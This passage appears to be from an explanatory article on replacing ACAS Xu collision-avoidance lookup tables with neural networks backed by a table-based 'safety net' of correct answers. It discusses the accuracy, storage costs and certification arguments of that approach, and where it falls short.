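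Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source counterparts of the system, one for horizontal and one for vertical avoidance. They ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong, rather than proving anything about boxes.

| System | Points in the tables | Share the networks got right | Size of the networks | Size of the safety net |
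|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

A network that makes fewer mistakes needs a smaller safety net. The vertical networks were wrong at about 810,000 points, so halving their mistakes would save about 110 MiB. Only a network that made no mistakes would need no safety net. But the safety argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. Christensen and colleagues conclude that even their worst network would be certifiable, because the safety net corrects every error.

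That conclusion is their own reading of EASA's guidance, not a decision by EASA. In their abstract, they attribute the demand for 100% correct outputs to the guidance, but in their introduction they describe the built-in protection as exceeding EASA's requirements. Safety nets are therefore one way to satisfy a regulator, and may be stricter than necessary.

High average accuracy would still be a poor reason to remove system-level protection. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that neural networks matched the ACAS Xu tables in only about 57% to 70% of the situations that require an avoidance manoeuvre. If 95% of situations required no manoeuvre, a network that got all of those right and 60% of the others right would still average 98%.

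The guarantee in the newer study is also limited to the points in the tables, so the system rounds each real situation to the nearest point, while the original system interpolates between points. The horizontal tables contain 32 distances up to 56,000 feet, spaced about 1,800 feet apart on average. A full-scale ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points in each part of its tables, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version, so its safety net would probably be much larger.

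Safety nets of this kind also require a complete table of correct answers. Nobody can produce a table that covers every possible camera image, so the backup for a pedestrian detector has to work differently, for example by using radar. Such a backup will miss some of the network's errors.
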